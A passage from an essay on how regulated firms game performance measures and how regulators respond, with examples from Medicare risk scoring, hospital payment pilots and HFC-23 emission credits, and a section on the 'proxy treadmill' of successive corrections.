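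Keeping the criteria secret has a similar effect, but people work them out over time, and officials who know them can sell or leak them. Secrecy is also hard to defend in public law, since a hospital should be able to find out what it will be punished for.

Another way to make gaming risky is to judge it after the event. For example, a law can let the tax authority reject any scheme whose only purpose is to avoid tax, even one nobody had thought of when the law was written. But companies then face uncertainty and long disputes, and whoever judges may have favourites. Manheim suggests limiting this discretion, for example by announcing the measures in advance and choosing only their weights afterwards.

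Weaker incentives reduce gaming because there is less to gain from it, but they also reduce honest effort. A later version of the HFC-23 rules gave credits only for waste up to 1 per cent of output, so a factory gained nothing by producing more waste than that. Most factories never used this version, because demand for their credits had collapsed.

Finally, a government can test a rule before it applies to everyone. In 2016 Medicare randomly chose 67 of 196 metropolitan areas for a trial in which hospitals became responsible for the whole cost of a hip or knee replacement, including care after discharge. Amy Finkelstein and colleagues (2018) found that hospitals sent fewer patients to nursing facilities, with no sign of worse care in the first year. But a pilot delays the benefits of a good rule, and companies may take longer than a year to learn to game it.

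An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a rule that has stopped working. It also gives lobbyists a regular chance to weaken a good one, and companies may not invest in equipment that pays off only if the rule survives.

### The proxy treadmill

Often, a regulator rewards a measure, companies find a way to inflate it, and the regulator adds a correction, which companies then learn to exploit. John and colleagues call this the proxy treadmill. Everyone may work harder each year without the measure becoming a better guide to the goal.

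Medicare has been revising its risk scores for two decades as private plans respond to them. Because these plans recorded more diagnoses than traditional Medicare, Congress required a cut to all their scores, now at least 5.9 per cent. In 2024, 16 per cent of members were in plans whose extra recording was smaller than the cut, while eight companies exceeded traditional Medicare by more than 20 per cent. The cut therefore penalises plans that record less and leaves the others with a gain. Between 2024 and 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) phased in a model designed to make payments less sensitive to extra recording. For 2027, CMS will also ignore diagnoses that insurers find by searching medical records without linking them to a recorded visit, but its announcement already contains an exception for patients who switch insurers.

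Each correction needs data, staff and appeals, and insurers hire specialists to respond. Some corrections do help. MedPAC estimates that private plans' scores were 14 per cent too high in 2024 and will be about 10 per cent too high in 2026, before the 5.9 per cent cut is applied, and it attributes the improvement to the new model.

The returns from successive corrections are likely to shrink, though. Suppose the first correction saves $500 million a year and costs everyone involved $50 million, the second saves another $100 million and costs $60 million, and the third saves $30 million and costs $70 million. The regulator should stop after the second and tolerate the remaining gaming, or look for a different measure. AI developers could face the same choice if they agreed to limit perplexity and then had to add limits on whatever perplexity left out.

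Replacing the measure can be cheaper than correcting it again. Munnings and colleagues suggest paying factories directly for the equipment that destroys HFC-23 instead of for each ton destroyed. A factory would then gain nothing by making more of the gas, and inspectors would only need to check that the equipment was running.
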